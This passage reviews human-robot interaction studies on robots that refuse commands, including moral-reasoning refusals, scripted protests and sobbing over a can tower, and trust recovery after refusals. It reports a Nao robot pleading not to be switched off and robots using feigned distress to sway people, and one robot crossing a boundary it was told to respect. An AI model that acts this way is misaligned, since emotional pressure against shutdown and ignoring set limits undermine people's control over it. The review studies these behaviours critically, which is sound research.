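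All of this evidence comes from online participants. Jackson and Williams planned in 2018 to repeat the work in person, but the experiments that followed used video. They later explained that they could not ethically require people to ask a robot for something those people believed was immoral. Role play offers a way around this. Mott and colleagues had students read improper requests from a laptop to a robot in the same room.

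### Checking every reading first

The 2020 system moves the moral check ahead of the question. It starts with the set *I* of possible readings of a command. For each reading *i*, the robot copies its knowledge of the world and simulates carrying out the command in that copy. It looks for a sequence of actions that would achieve the result without any forbidden action or forbidden state, and checks that the conditions for each action hold. It assumes that the actions themselves succeed, so it won't foresee falling over. If *R*(*i*) is the set of reasons it finds against a reading, the acceptable readings are

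$$A=\{\,i\in I : R(i)=\varnothing\,\}$$

The robot's reply depends on how many readings are left in *A*:

- If there are several, it asks which of them the person meant.
- If there is one, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant and starts work.
- If there are none, it refuses and gives the reason against each reading.

Jackson and Williams gave a demonstration with a simulated robot that was forbidden to destroy anything or to pick up a fragile vase. When told to get "the notebook", it asked whether the person meant the green one or the red one. When told to get "the vase", it said it assumed the person meant the plastic one, explained that it could not get the fragile one, and set off. When told to destroy "the notebook", it refused to destroy either one.

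In their main example, a man or woman arriving first at the office decides that working alone deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to "go steal the cash box". There are two boxes, so

$$I=\{\text{steal(green box)},\ \text{steal(red box)}\}$$

The old program would ask which box the person wanted it to steal, while the new one simulates stealing each box. Stealing is a forbidden action, so each simulation produces a reason against that reading, and *A* is empty. The robot replies that it cannot steal the green box "because 'steal' is forbidden action", then says the same about the red one.

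The robot refuses here only because the person used the word "steal". A thief would more likely say "bring me the cash box", and bringing things is normally allowed. To refuse that command, the robot would need a rule about the boxes themselves, like the one that protected the fragile vase.

The system can also leave people uninformed. If there were two plastic vases as well as the fragile one, a robot following the published procedure would ask which plastic vase the person wanted and not mention the fragile one. Someone who wanted the fragile vase wouldn't learn why the robot hadn't offered it. If the robot acts on the only acceptable reading, it may choose the wrong object, because the person may have meant one it can't see. Jackson and Williams recommend asking for confirmation where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. They also acknowledge that "Take the thing to the place"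 could have thousands of readings, too many to simulate or list. In such cases the robot could check and mention just two or three likely readings, or say which phrase it didn't understand.

### The cash-box experiment

To test the new system, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 Americans one of two videos of the cash-box scene. The videos were identical except for Pepper's final reply, which was the actual output of either the old or the new program.

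| Rating | With the new reply | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's intelligence | Higher | 798 |
| Appropriateness of the reply | Higher | 7,691 |
| How permissible the robot would think it to obey | Lower | 12,924 |
| How permissible the viewer thought it to obey | Lower | 18.7 |

The refusal did well despite its clumsy grammar and repetition. But the comparison is unfair to the old program, because its video stops at the question. In the journal version, Jackson and Williams (2022) point out that the person would next have chosen a box and the robot would have refused to steal it. They accept that showing this refusal might shrink the differences but doubt that it would remove them, since refusing to steal one box does not rule out stealing the other.

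The earlier experiments also stopped at the question, so they show what people think while a robot appears to be about to do something wrong. In practice, that impression might last only until the robot's next sentence. If a refusal a few seconds later corrected it, the old order of asking before refusing would mainly waste time, but if people remained more accepting of theft after hearing the refusal, the problem would be much more serious. An experiment could settle this by extending the video to include the refusal.

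### Whether implied willingness is the cause

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the command, rather than the robot's question, may have changed people's minds in the studies with two computers. The person in the video seems polite and reasonable, so viewers might suppose that there was a good reason to knock over a computer. The comparison group never heard that command, so the experiment can't separate the command's effect from that of Pepper's reply. Jackson suggests asking people for their first ratings after the command but before the robot speaks.

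The cash-box experiment partly addresses this problem. Everybody heard the same command, so the command alone can't account for the difference between the groups. Hearing about stealing more often can't either, because the refusal uses the word more often than the question does. But the experiment collected no ratings before the exchange, and the refusal openly states that stealing is forbidden, so the question may have made viewers more accepting, or the refusal may have made them stricter. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities when they write that their approach reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it. A third video that ended before Pepper replied would help distinguish between these explanations.

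The strongest evidence is that the question changes what people infer about the robot. In all the experiments, people who heard the robot ask which object to destroy, knock over or steal thought it more likely to find the act permissible, as the account based on Grice predicts. It is less clear whether this inference changes people's own judgement of the act. The papers analyse the two ratings separately, so they do not show whether the people who thought the robot was willing were also the ones who became more accepting.

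People may also have changed their minds about the facts rather than about right and wrong. Jackson and Williams wonder whether participants concluded that damaging important equipment was acceptable, that the computers were not important, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it knock them over. Someone who decides the computers must be broken can still believe just as firmly that people shouldn't destroy valuable equipment. A change in beliefs about the facts seems especially likely in the text studies, where participants were told that the robot had received ethical training. If such a robot seemed willing to destroy a computer, they could reasonably suspect that the computer didn't matter.

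Theft is harder to explain away, because calling an act stealing already implies that it is wrong. If people were mostly revising their beliefs about the facts, a question about stealing should affect their own judgement less than their view of the robot. The cash-box results fit this prediction, with Bayes factors of 18.7 and 12,924 from the same 80 people. They are only a hint, because the same pattern would appear if people held firmer views about theft. Interviews would test this more directly, and Jackson and Williams recommend holding them in person.

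### Questions that express doubt

A robot can ask about a command without implying that it is willing to obey. "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" is one of the replies that Jackson and Williams proposed to test. It casts doubt on the command instead of asking for a detail needed to carry it out. The answer is useful even to a robot that intends to refuse, because the person may have misspoken or may want to withdraw the command. Listeners can therefore make sense of the question without assuming that the robot is willing.

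The question still needs careful wording. Computers routinely ask people whether they really want to delete a file, then delete it when they say yes. A person could take "Do you really want me to…?" the same way and expect the robot to obey once they confirm. Pepper's question in the wallet experiment, "Are you sure that you should be asking me…?", is safer because it challenges the request. Viewers were no more accepting of the act after hearing this question than after hearing a rebuke. That result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't compare Pepper's question with one about which wallet to search.

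Robots that use language models also need to distinguish questions that reveal a hazard from questions that imply the robot will comply. Derner's system treats asking about an unsafe instruction as a smaller mistake than refusing a clear one, which is sensible if the question reveals the hazard. "Is that bottle bleach?" could do this, but "Shall I pour it into the left beaker or the right?" suggests that the robot has already agreed to pour.

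### Duration, behaviour and replication

Nobody has measured how long the shift in judgement lasts. The first text study took 4.2 minutes on average, so participants gave their second ratings almost immediately. Williams and colleagues limit their claim to the norms that people apply within the scenario. In 2022, Jackson was still asking whether the effect would outlast the encounter and whether it would continue once people left the room.

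The studies don't show an effect on behaviour either. Participants rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to damage a computer or steal a cash box, not whether they might do so themselves. People could become more relaxed about what a robot does without becoming more likely to steal themselves. To test for a lasting effect on behaviour, researchers would need to bring people back days later and give them a chance to break the same norm, preferably without the robot present.

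The effect on trust is also unknown. Williams and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about trust and likeability but left the results out of the paper after comments from reviewers. Jackson and Williams expected people to lose trust in a robot that seemed willing to do wrong, and planned to test this. The cash-box experiment measured intelligence and appropriateness instead.

The 2019 video study supports the text results, although it changed too much to count as an exact replication. All four experiments come from one laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, and none appears to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026. The laboratory's 2026 replication, by Mott and colleagues, concerned the politeness of refusals, not questions about which object a person means.

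The closest recent work is a 2025 experiment by Hanson and colleagues. Their worry about refusals that cite only inability rests on a similar inference, but they measured which refusal people preferred, not whether any refusal made people more accepting of the act. They say the earlier studies showed that robots can weaken moral norms, but in 2021 Briggs and colleagues, two of whom ran those studies, called the evidence preliminary.

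## Experiments in which people work with a robot that refuses

When a robot refuses an order, the person who gave it has to decide whether to repeat it, ask for something else or give up. The people who watched Pepper ask which cash box to steal did not have to respond to it. Experiments in which people give the orders themselves can show what they do after a refusal, and some also track how their trust changes in the minutes that follow.

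### A protest over a tower of cans

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, report the first experiments in a series that ran from 2012 to 2015. Tufts students were told to command a Nao robot in ordinary speech. The room held a blue, a yellow and a red tower of aluminium cans, and the red one lacked its top can. When the experimenter stepped out, the robot greeted the student, put the last can in place and raised its arms. It introduced itself as Noah, then said it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build.

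The student's task was to have the robot knock towers down. One was enough, but the instructions said that the more cans fell, the better. For ten students, the robot knocked down any tower they named. For another ten, it protested when they named the red one, and its response depended on how many times they had given the order:

1. "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. "But I worked really hard on it!"
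3. "Please, no!" The robot then knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises.
4. The robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over, sobbing again.

If a student switched to another tower after the sobbing and later came back to the red one, the robot protested at least once more before it obeyed. An experimenter outside the room controlled the robot and followed this script.

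All ten students with the obedient robot had it knock down the red tower. Four of the ten who met a protest left the tower standing. Suppose that four of the 20 students would have spared the tower whatever the robot did. The probability that all four happened to be in the protest group is

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4}=\frac{210}{4845}\approx 0.043$$

That is just below the usual 5% threshold, but Briggs and Scheutz used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a protest might provoke people into knocking the tower down. A two-sided test doubles the figure to about 0.087, so the first experiment alone is weak evidence. They then tested 13 more students with the protesting robot. Eight left the tower standing, though one of them had never ordered the robot to knock it down.

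In the first experiment, eight of the ten students turned to another tower after the robot protested, but some of them later returned to the red tower and insisted. The other two had already knocked down the alternatives. One student tried to bargain by telling the robot to knock the tower down and then rebuild it, although the instruction sheet listed only four commands that the robot could understand.

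The protest made students less comfortable ordering the robot to destroy the red tower. They rated their comfort at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 8.5 for students who met no protest. Yet Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in comfort between the students who went ahead and those who relented. In the second experiment, those who went ahead were more confident that somebody was controlling the robot remotely, which was true (7.6 against 4.4 for those who relented).

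Briggs and Scheutz suggest that people see the robot's sobbing as a trick if they think a person controls it, but as a sign of something worth avoiding if they think it acts on its own. That is plausible, but the students said which they believed only after the task, and some who had made the robot cry may have found it comforting to believe that a person controlled it.

### Changing the builder, the body and the voice

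Later experiments varied who had built the tower, what the robot looked like and how it protested. In one experiment, one robot built the tower and a different robot protested. Another replaced the humanoid Nao with a Roomba Create, which has no face or arms. Briggs and colleagues report that across the whole series, roughly a third to a half of participants stopped before the robot had used up its protests, regardless of these changes.

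All of those robots spoke, however, and according to one theory, people treat machines as social partners because a voice suggests a human presence. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz therefore compared a spoken protest with a written one in *When Robots Object*. They kept the Nao's script and gestures nearly the same for both groups, but half of the students saw its words on a laptop that beeped with each message. A crying-face emoticon replaced the sobbing. The researchers discarded 11 of the 53 sessions because of technical faults, which left 21 students in each group.

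| Experiment | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| First, no protest | 10 | 0 |
| First, spoken protest | 10 | 4 |
| Second, spoken protest | 13 | 8 |
| Comparison, spoken protest | 21 | 8 |
| Comparison, written protest | 21 | 11 |

The difference between speech and writing was not significant (p = 0.536), and with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz nonetheless conclude that speech may be slightly more effective. Their counts suggest the opposite, since 62% of the students who heard the protest knocked the tower down, compared with 48% of those who read it. They based their conclusion on a statistical estimate of the difference between the groups, and the most likely explanation is that somebody misread its sign.

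The students' reasons for sparing a tower did depend on whether the robot protested in speech or in writing. After a spoken protest, four of the six who gave a reason mentioned the robot's emotional display. After a written one, ten of the eleven who gave a reason mentioned its reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. This suggests that a robot doesn't need to sob aloud to change people's minds. But in both groups the robot knelt with its head in its hands and pleaded that it had worked hard, so neither group saw a robot object calmly.

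Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz acknowledge that no experiment in the series included a plain refusal. A robot that said only "I won't knock down the red tower" might have saved as many towers, in which case neither the reason the robot gave nor the distress it showed made a difference.

### Why giving way to distress is not trust

The students who spared the tower complied with the robot's protest without having to rely on the robot. Lee and See's test for trust requires a sense of risk as well as a free choice, and the students risked nothing by leaving some cans standing, especially as they could complete the task with another tower. By contrast, a warehouse worker who gives up on a crate because the robot says it is too heavy relies on the robot's judgement, since the worker loses time if the robot has misjudged the load.

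Pity, guilt and embarrassment explain the students' behaviour at least as well. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the researcher Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to be distressed. One of the tower students wrote that they were "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. Someone who feels manipulated may well give in once and trust the robot less afterwards. The experiments did not test this, but students whose robot protested rated it less cooperative than the other students did (6.1 against 8.7 out of 9).

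Students' compliance isn't good evidence that they saw the robot's protest as legitimate either. Some may have thought the robot had a claim to the tower it had built, while others may just have wanted it to stop crying.

A designer could still argue that distress works. In the case Briggs and Scheutz had in mind, a sob might make a person think again before overriding a robot's ethical objection. But a robot that sobs over every refusal gives people a false idea of what is at stake, and they may stop taking it seriously once they realise that it feels nothing. Persistent students also learned from the script that the robot would obey on the fourth order. A robot with a good reason to refuse should not give way just because somebody repeats the command.

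### A request not to be switched off

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied how people respond when a robot's plea conflicts with another person's instruction. Their 106 participants were students in Hungary who had never dealt with a humanoid robot. Before doing a short task with a Nao robot, such as guiding it across a table of picture tiles, each student was told to switch it off at the end. As they went to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

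Őrsi and colleagues count 35 of the 106 students (33%) as leaving the robot on, but that figure overstates how defiant the students were. The experimenter was in the room behind a partition, and the 35 seem to include students who said they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured undecided students that switching the robot off would not harm it, and apparently everyone switched it off in the end. The 33% is better read as the share who didn't switch the robot off right away, and it doesn't show how many would have refused a second instruction.

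Every student heard the plea, so there was no comparison group. It seems unlikely that a third of them would have left the robot on without it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the students' surprise that the robot spoke at all.

The researchers also varied the student's position. Some students and the robot guided each other, some directed the robot, and some only talked to it. The researchers expected people to give way more readily to an equal than to a subordinate, but similar shares of the three groups left the robot on (34%, 29% and 36%). Students who had directed the robot did take less time than the others to switch it off, if they did so, and more time to decide to leave it on.

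These results fit the view that yielding to a robot is different from trusting it. Students who felt more at ease with the robot were more likely to switch it off, while those who reported more tension after its plea were more likely to leave it on. The link with tension is partly built into the questionnaire, though, because two of the four statements that measured tension were about being unsure whether to switch the robot off and struggling to choose between it and the experimenter. Students who asked the experimenter what to do would naturally agree with both. Őrsi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the tense students obeyed a frightened robot or were too startled to act.

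Őrsi and colleagues compare their result with two earlier experiments. In 2007, Bartneck and colleagues told people that switching a robot off would erase its memory and personality. Everyone switched it off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable. In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues let people choose whether to switch a robot off, and about a third left it on when it objected. The share was similar in the Hungarian experiment, where students received a direct instruction. But the two experiments may not have counted hesitant people in the same way, so the similarity doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

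### A teammate who does not come at once

A game about fighting a fire comes closer to the refusals that a working robot would have to make. In an earlier experiment, the same research group had people search an unfamiliar place with two rover robots. Participants doubted not only a robot's ability but also its willingness to help when it failed to come at critical moments. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation*, built the game to find out how trust develops after a robot declines to help. (The paper shares its main title with Kuzmenko and Shvai's, but it is a separate study.)

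The 38 participants, 24 of them online, played a game of about 20 minutes in which they searched a burning building on a computer screen. A training session first showed them what the robot could do. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. The rest of the time, the robot patrolled the building by itself and was often out of sight.

Halfway through the game, the player called the robot to a fire. The robot refused at first because it was helping another character leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half of the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come "right now" because it had to help somebody get out of the building "first". After 30 seconds, the robot came back to help, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

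The game paused nine times to ask, "How much do you trust your robot companion now?" on a scale from 1 to 10. The first four ratings came before the refusal, the fifth came at the refusal, and the last four followed as the team put out more fires. The average ratings were:

| When players rated the robot | "I'm busy" | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal (fourth rating) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
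| At the refusal (fifth) | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game (ninth) | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust rose slightly over the first four ratings, then fell by more than three points at the next. The explanation did little to reduce the drop, but by the end of the game the players who had read it had regained 98% of the trust they had lost, while the others had regained about half.

The groups' final ratings differed significantly (p = 0.026). The test statistic, *U* = 105, also gives a sense of the size of the effect. With 19 players in each group, there are 19 × 19 = 361 ways to pair a player from one group with a player from the other. Counting ties as half, the player who had read the explanation gave the higher final rating in

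$$1-\frac{105}{361}\approx 71\%$$

of those pairs. That is a sizeable effect, though with so few players its true size could be much smaller or larger.

Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and only later consider the reason. Another possible reading is that the explanation helped because the robot's later behaviour matched it. When the message appeared, the player couldn't check whether anyone needed rescuing, but "right now" and "first" implied that the robot would come afterwards, and half a minute later it did. An experiment in which the robot gave the same explanation but never came would show which reading is better.

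The two messages differ in more than the presence of a reason. "I'm busy" is curt and doesn't say when the robot will be free, while the longer message is more courteous, implies a promise to return and justifies the refusal by appealing to somebody's safety. So the experiment shows that the longer message worked better than a curt one, but not which part of it helped. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen (2024) in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting to a failure of integrity repaired it least. An evacuee in danger is an outside circumstance, so that result somewhat supports the idea that the content of the reason mattered.

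The questionnaires give much weaker evidence than the ratings that the explanation protected trust. Players completed the Trust Perception Scale before and after the game, and their average scores fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 points with the explanation. These falls differ by only 0.56 points, which is no evidence that the explanation protected trust on this measure, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against p = 0.090). They used a test designed for comparing separate groups. A test that compared each player's second score with their first might have found both falls significant.

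Answers to some individual questions did favour the explanation. Players who had read it rated the robot higher than before on having integrity and acting as part of the team, while players who had not read it rated it lower. This would make sense if giving a reason mainly affects what people believe about a robot's motives. Such an effect would be harder to see in the overall results of a questionnaire that also covers reliability and skill.

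The game can't show whether people would choose to keep working with the robot, because players needed it for some of the fires and could only wait when it declined. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving people a real choice about when to use the robot. They also want to run a longer game, because players who read "I'm busy" might eventually recover their trust if the robot kept helping.

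### Asking permission and giving reasons

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 20 participants sat at a table and did a join-the-dots puzzle. Red tape on the floor, about a metre away, marked a comfort zone, and the experimenter told them that no robot should cross it. A Pepper robot then approached to "scan" the puzzle, and it had to come half a metre inside the line to do so.

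Each person experienced four versions. In two of them, Pepper stopped and asked, "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" In the other two, it crossed without asking. In one version of each pair, it also said that it had to come closer to collect information it needed for its next task. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and participants answered six questions about trust after each version.

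People trusted Pepper significantly more when it asked (p < 0.001). Explaining itself made no significant difference (p = 0.49), and didn't significantly reduce the effect of crossing uninvited. The lack of an effect is more striking because one of the six questions was whether the robot's explanation had been helpful, which should have favored the versions with an explanation. In interviews, participants said that being asked gave them a sense of control and made the robot easier to predict. One said he was "offended" when the robot crossed anyway and then asked to see his drawing.

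Pepper broke a rule that participants had good reason to expect it to keep, and put its own task ahead of their comfort, but it did not refuse a command. The firefighting robot also put another task ahead of the player's request, so the studies are partly comparable. Their results could differ because of the task, the timing, the sample or the measure.

The tasks differed in how good the reason was and how much people learned from it. Rescuing somebody from a fire is a far better reason for ignoring a person's wishes than scanning a puzzle. The players also couldn't see the evacuee, so the reason was new information to them. Pepper asked to see the paper as soon as the robot arrived, which quickly made its purpose obvious, and two participants thought the situation too simple to need an explanation. This could well account for some of the difference in results, but neither study varied the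 quality of the reason.

Several of Welzel and colleagues' participants blamed the timing. When Pepper crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards, and one woman said it should explain before crossing or not at all. The firefighting robot gave its reason as it declined. But late timing can't fully explain the result, because when Pepper asked permission, it gave its reason before crossing, and that explanation made no detectable difference either. Perhaps being asked had already satisfied people, so the reason added little.

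The samples are a less likely cause. Welzel and colleagues had fewer participants, but each person tried all four versions, which makes a comparison more sensitive. If anything, trust was lower when Pepper explained itself, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Given the margin of error, explaining could have raised trust by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from explaining, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

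How and when the researchers measured trust explains more of the difference between the two studies' results than anything else. Welzel and colleagues used a questionnaire straight after each short encounter with Pepper. In the firefighting game, the explanation made little difference to the rating at the refusal or to the questionnaire at the end. It helped only on the repeated single question, after several more minutes of successful teamwork. The participants who met Pepper had no such period to see whether the explanation held up. The two studies nearly agree on the measurements that are most alike.

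Welzel and colleagues' result on control is harder to apply to refusals. A firefighting robot that asks, "May I help somebody get out first?" might reduce trust less than one that announces its decision. But if the player says no, the robot has to abandon the evacuee or refuse anyway, and asking for permission and then ignoring the answer is likely to be worse than not asking. The question is honest only if the person has the authority to override the robot. When nobody may override a refusal, the robot can still offer a smaller choice, such as whether the player would rather wait or move on to a fire they can fight alone.

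### A choice that favours somebody else

A refusal is a choice, and Kox and colleagues found in *Trust violations due to error or choice* that an explanation repaired trust less fully after a choice than after an error. In their experiment, 44 students each did two simulated military missions with a partner. After a nearby explosion, the partner blamed a weak sensor in one mission and, in the other, its own decision to save time by taking the quickest route. The students rated the partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

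| What students rated | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed the sensor, its ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but its ability rating stayed a point lower. Admitting the choice made it seem *less* benevolent than before it explained anything. That explanation was clear and presumably true, but the students learned from it that their partner had put the schedule ahead of their safety.

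The firefighting robot also admitted that it had made a choice, yet its players rated its integrity higher at the end than at the beginning. The most obvious difference is who benefited. Kox and colleagues' partner exposed the student to danger to save time, whereas the firefighting robot left the player waiting to get somebody out of a burning building. The results suggest that people can accept a robot going against their wishes if it does so to help somebody in greater need. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in many other ways, including what the participants went through. An experiment could test this directly by keeping the refusal the same and changing the reason from a rescue to a tight schedule.

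### Beyond a single session

These experiments show little about trust beyond a single session. The tower and switch-off experiments recorded one decision each, and the firefighting robot declined once. Kox and colleagues' students did two missions, and they trusted their partner less in the second whichever explanation came first. Webb and colleagues also cite Esterwood and Robert (2023), who had a robot violate people's trust repeatedly. Apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore it fully. Those violations were not justified refusals, but people who are refused repeatedly may not care about the difference.

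None of the studies observed a robot refusing its ordinary users at work, such as in a hospital or a warehouse. Everybody who met one of these robots knew they were taking part in research, and nobody had a job to finish or a patient to look after. A field study could show whether people argue, do the job themselves or stop asking the robot, and whether they change their minds when its reasons turn out to be wrong. For example, a firefighter who twice hears from a robot that somebody needs evacuating, and then finds an empty corridor, may not believe it the third time.
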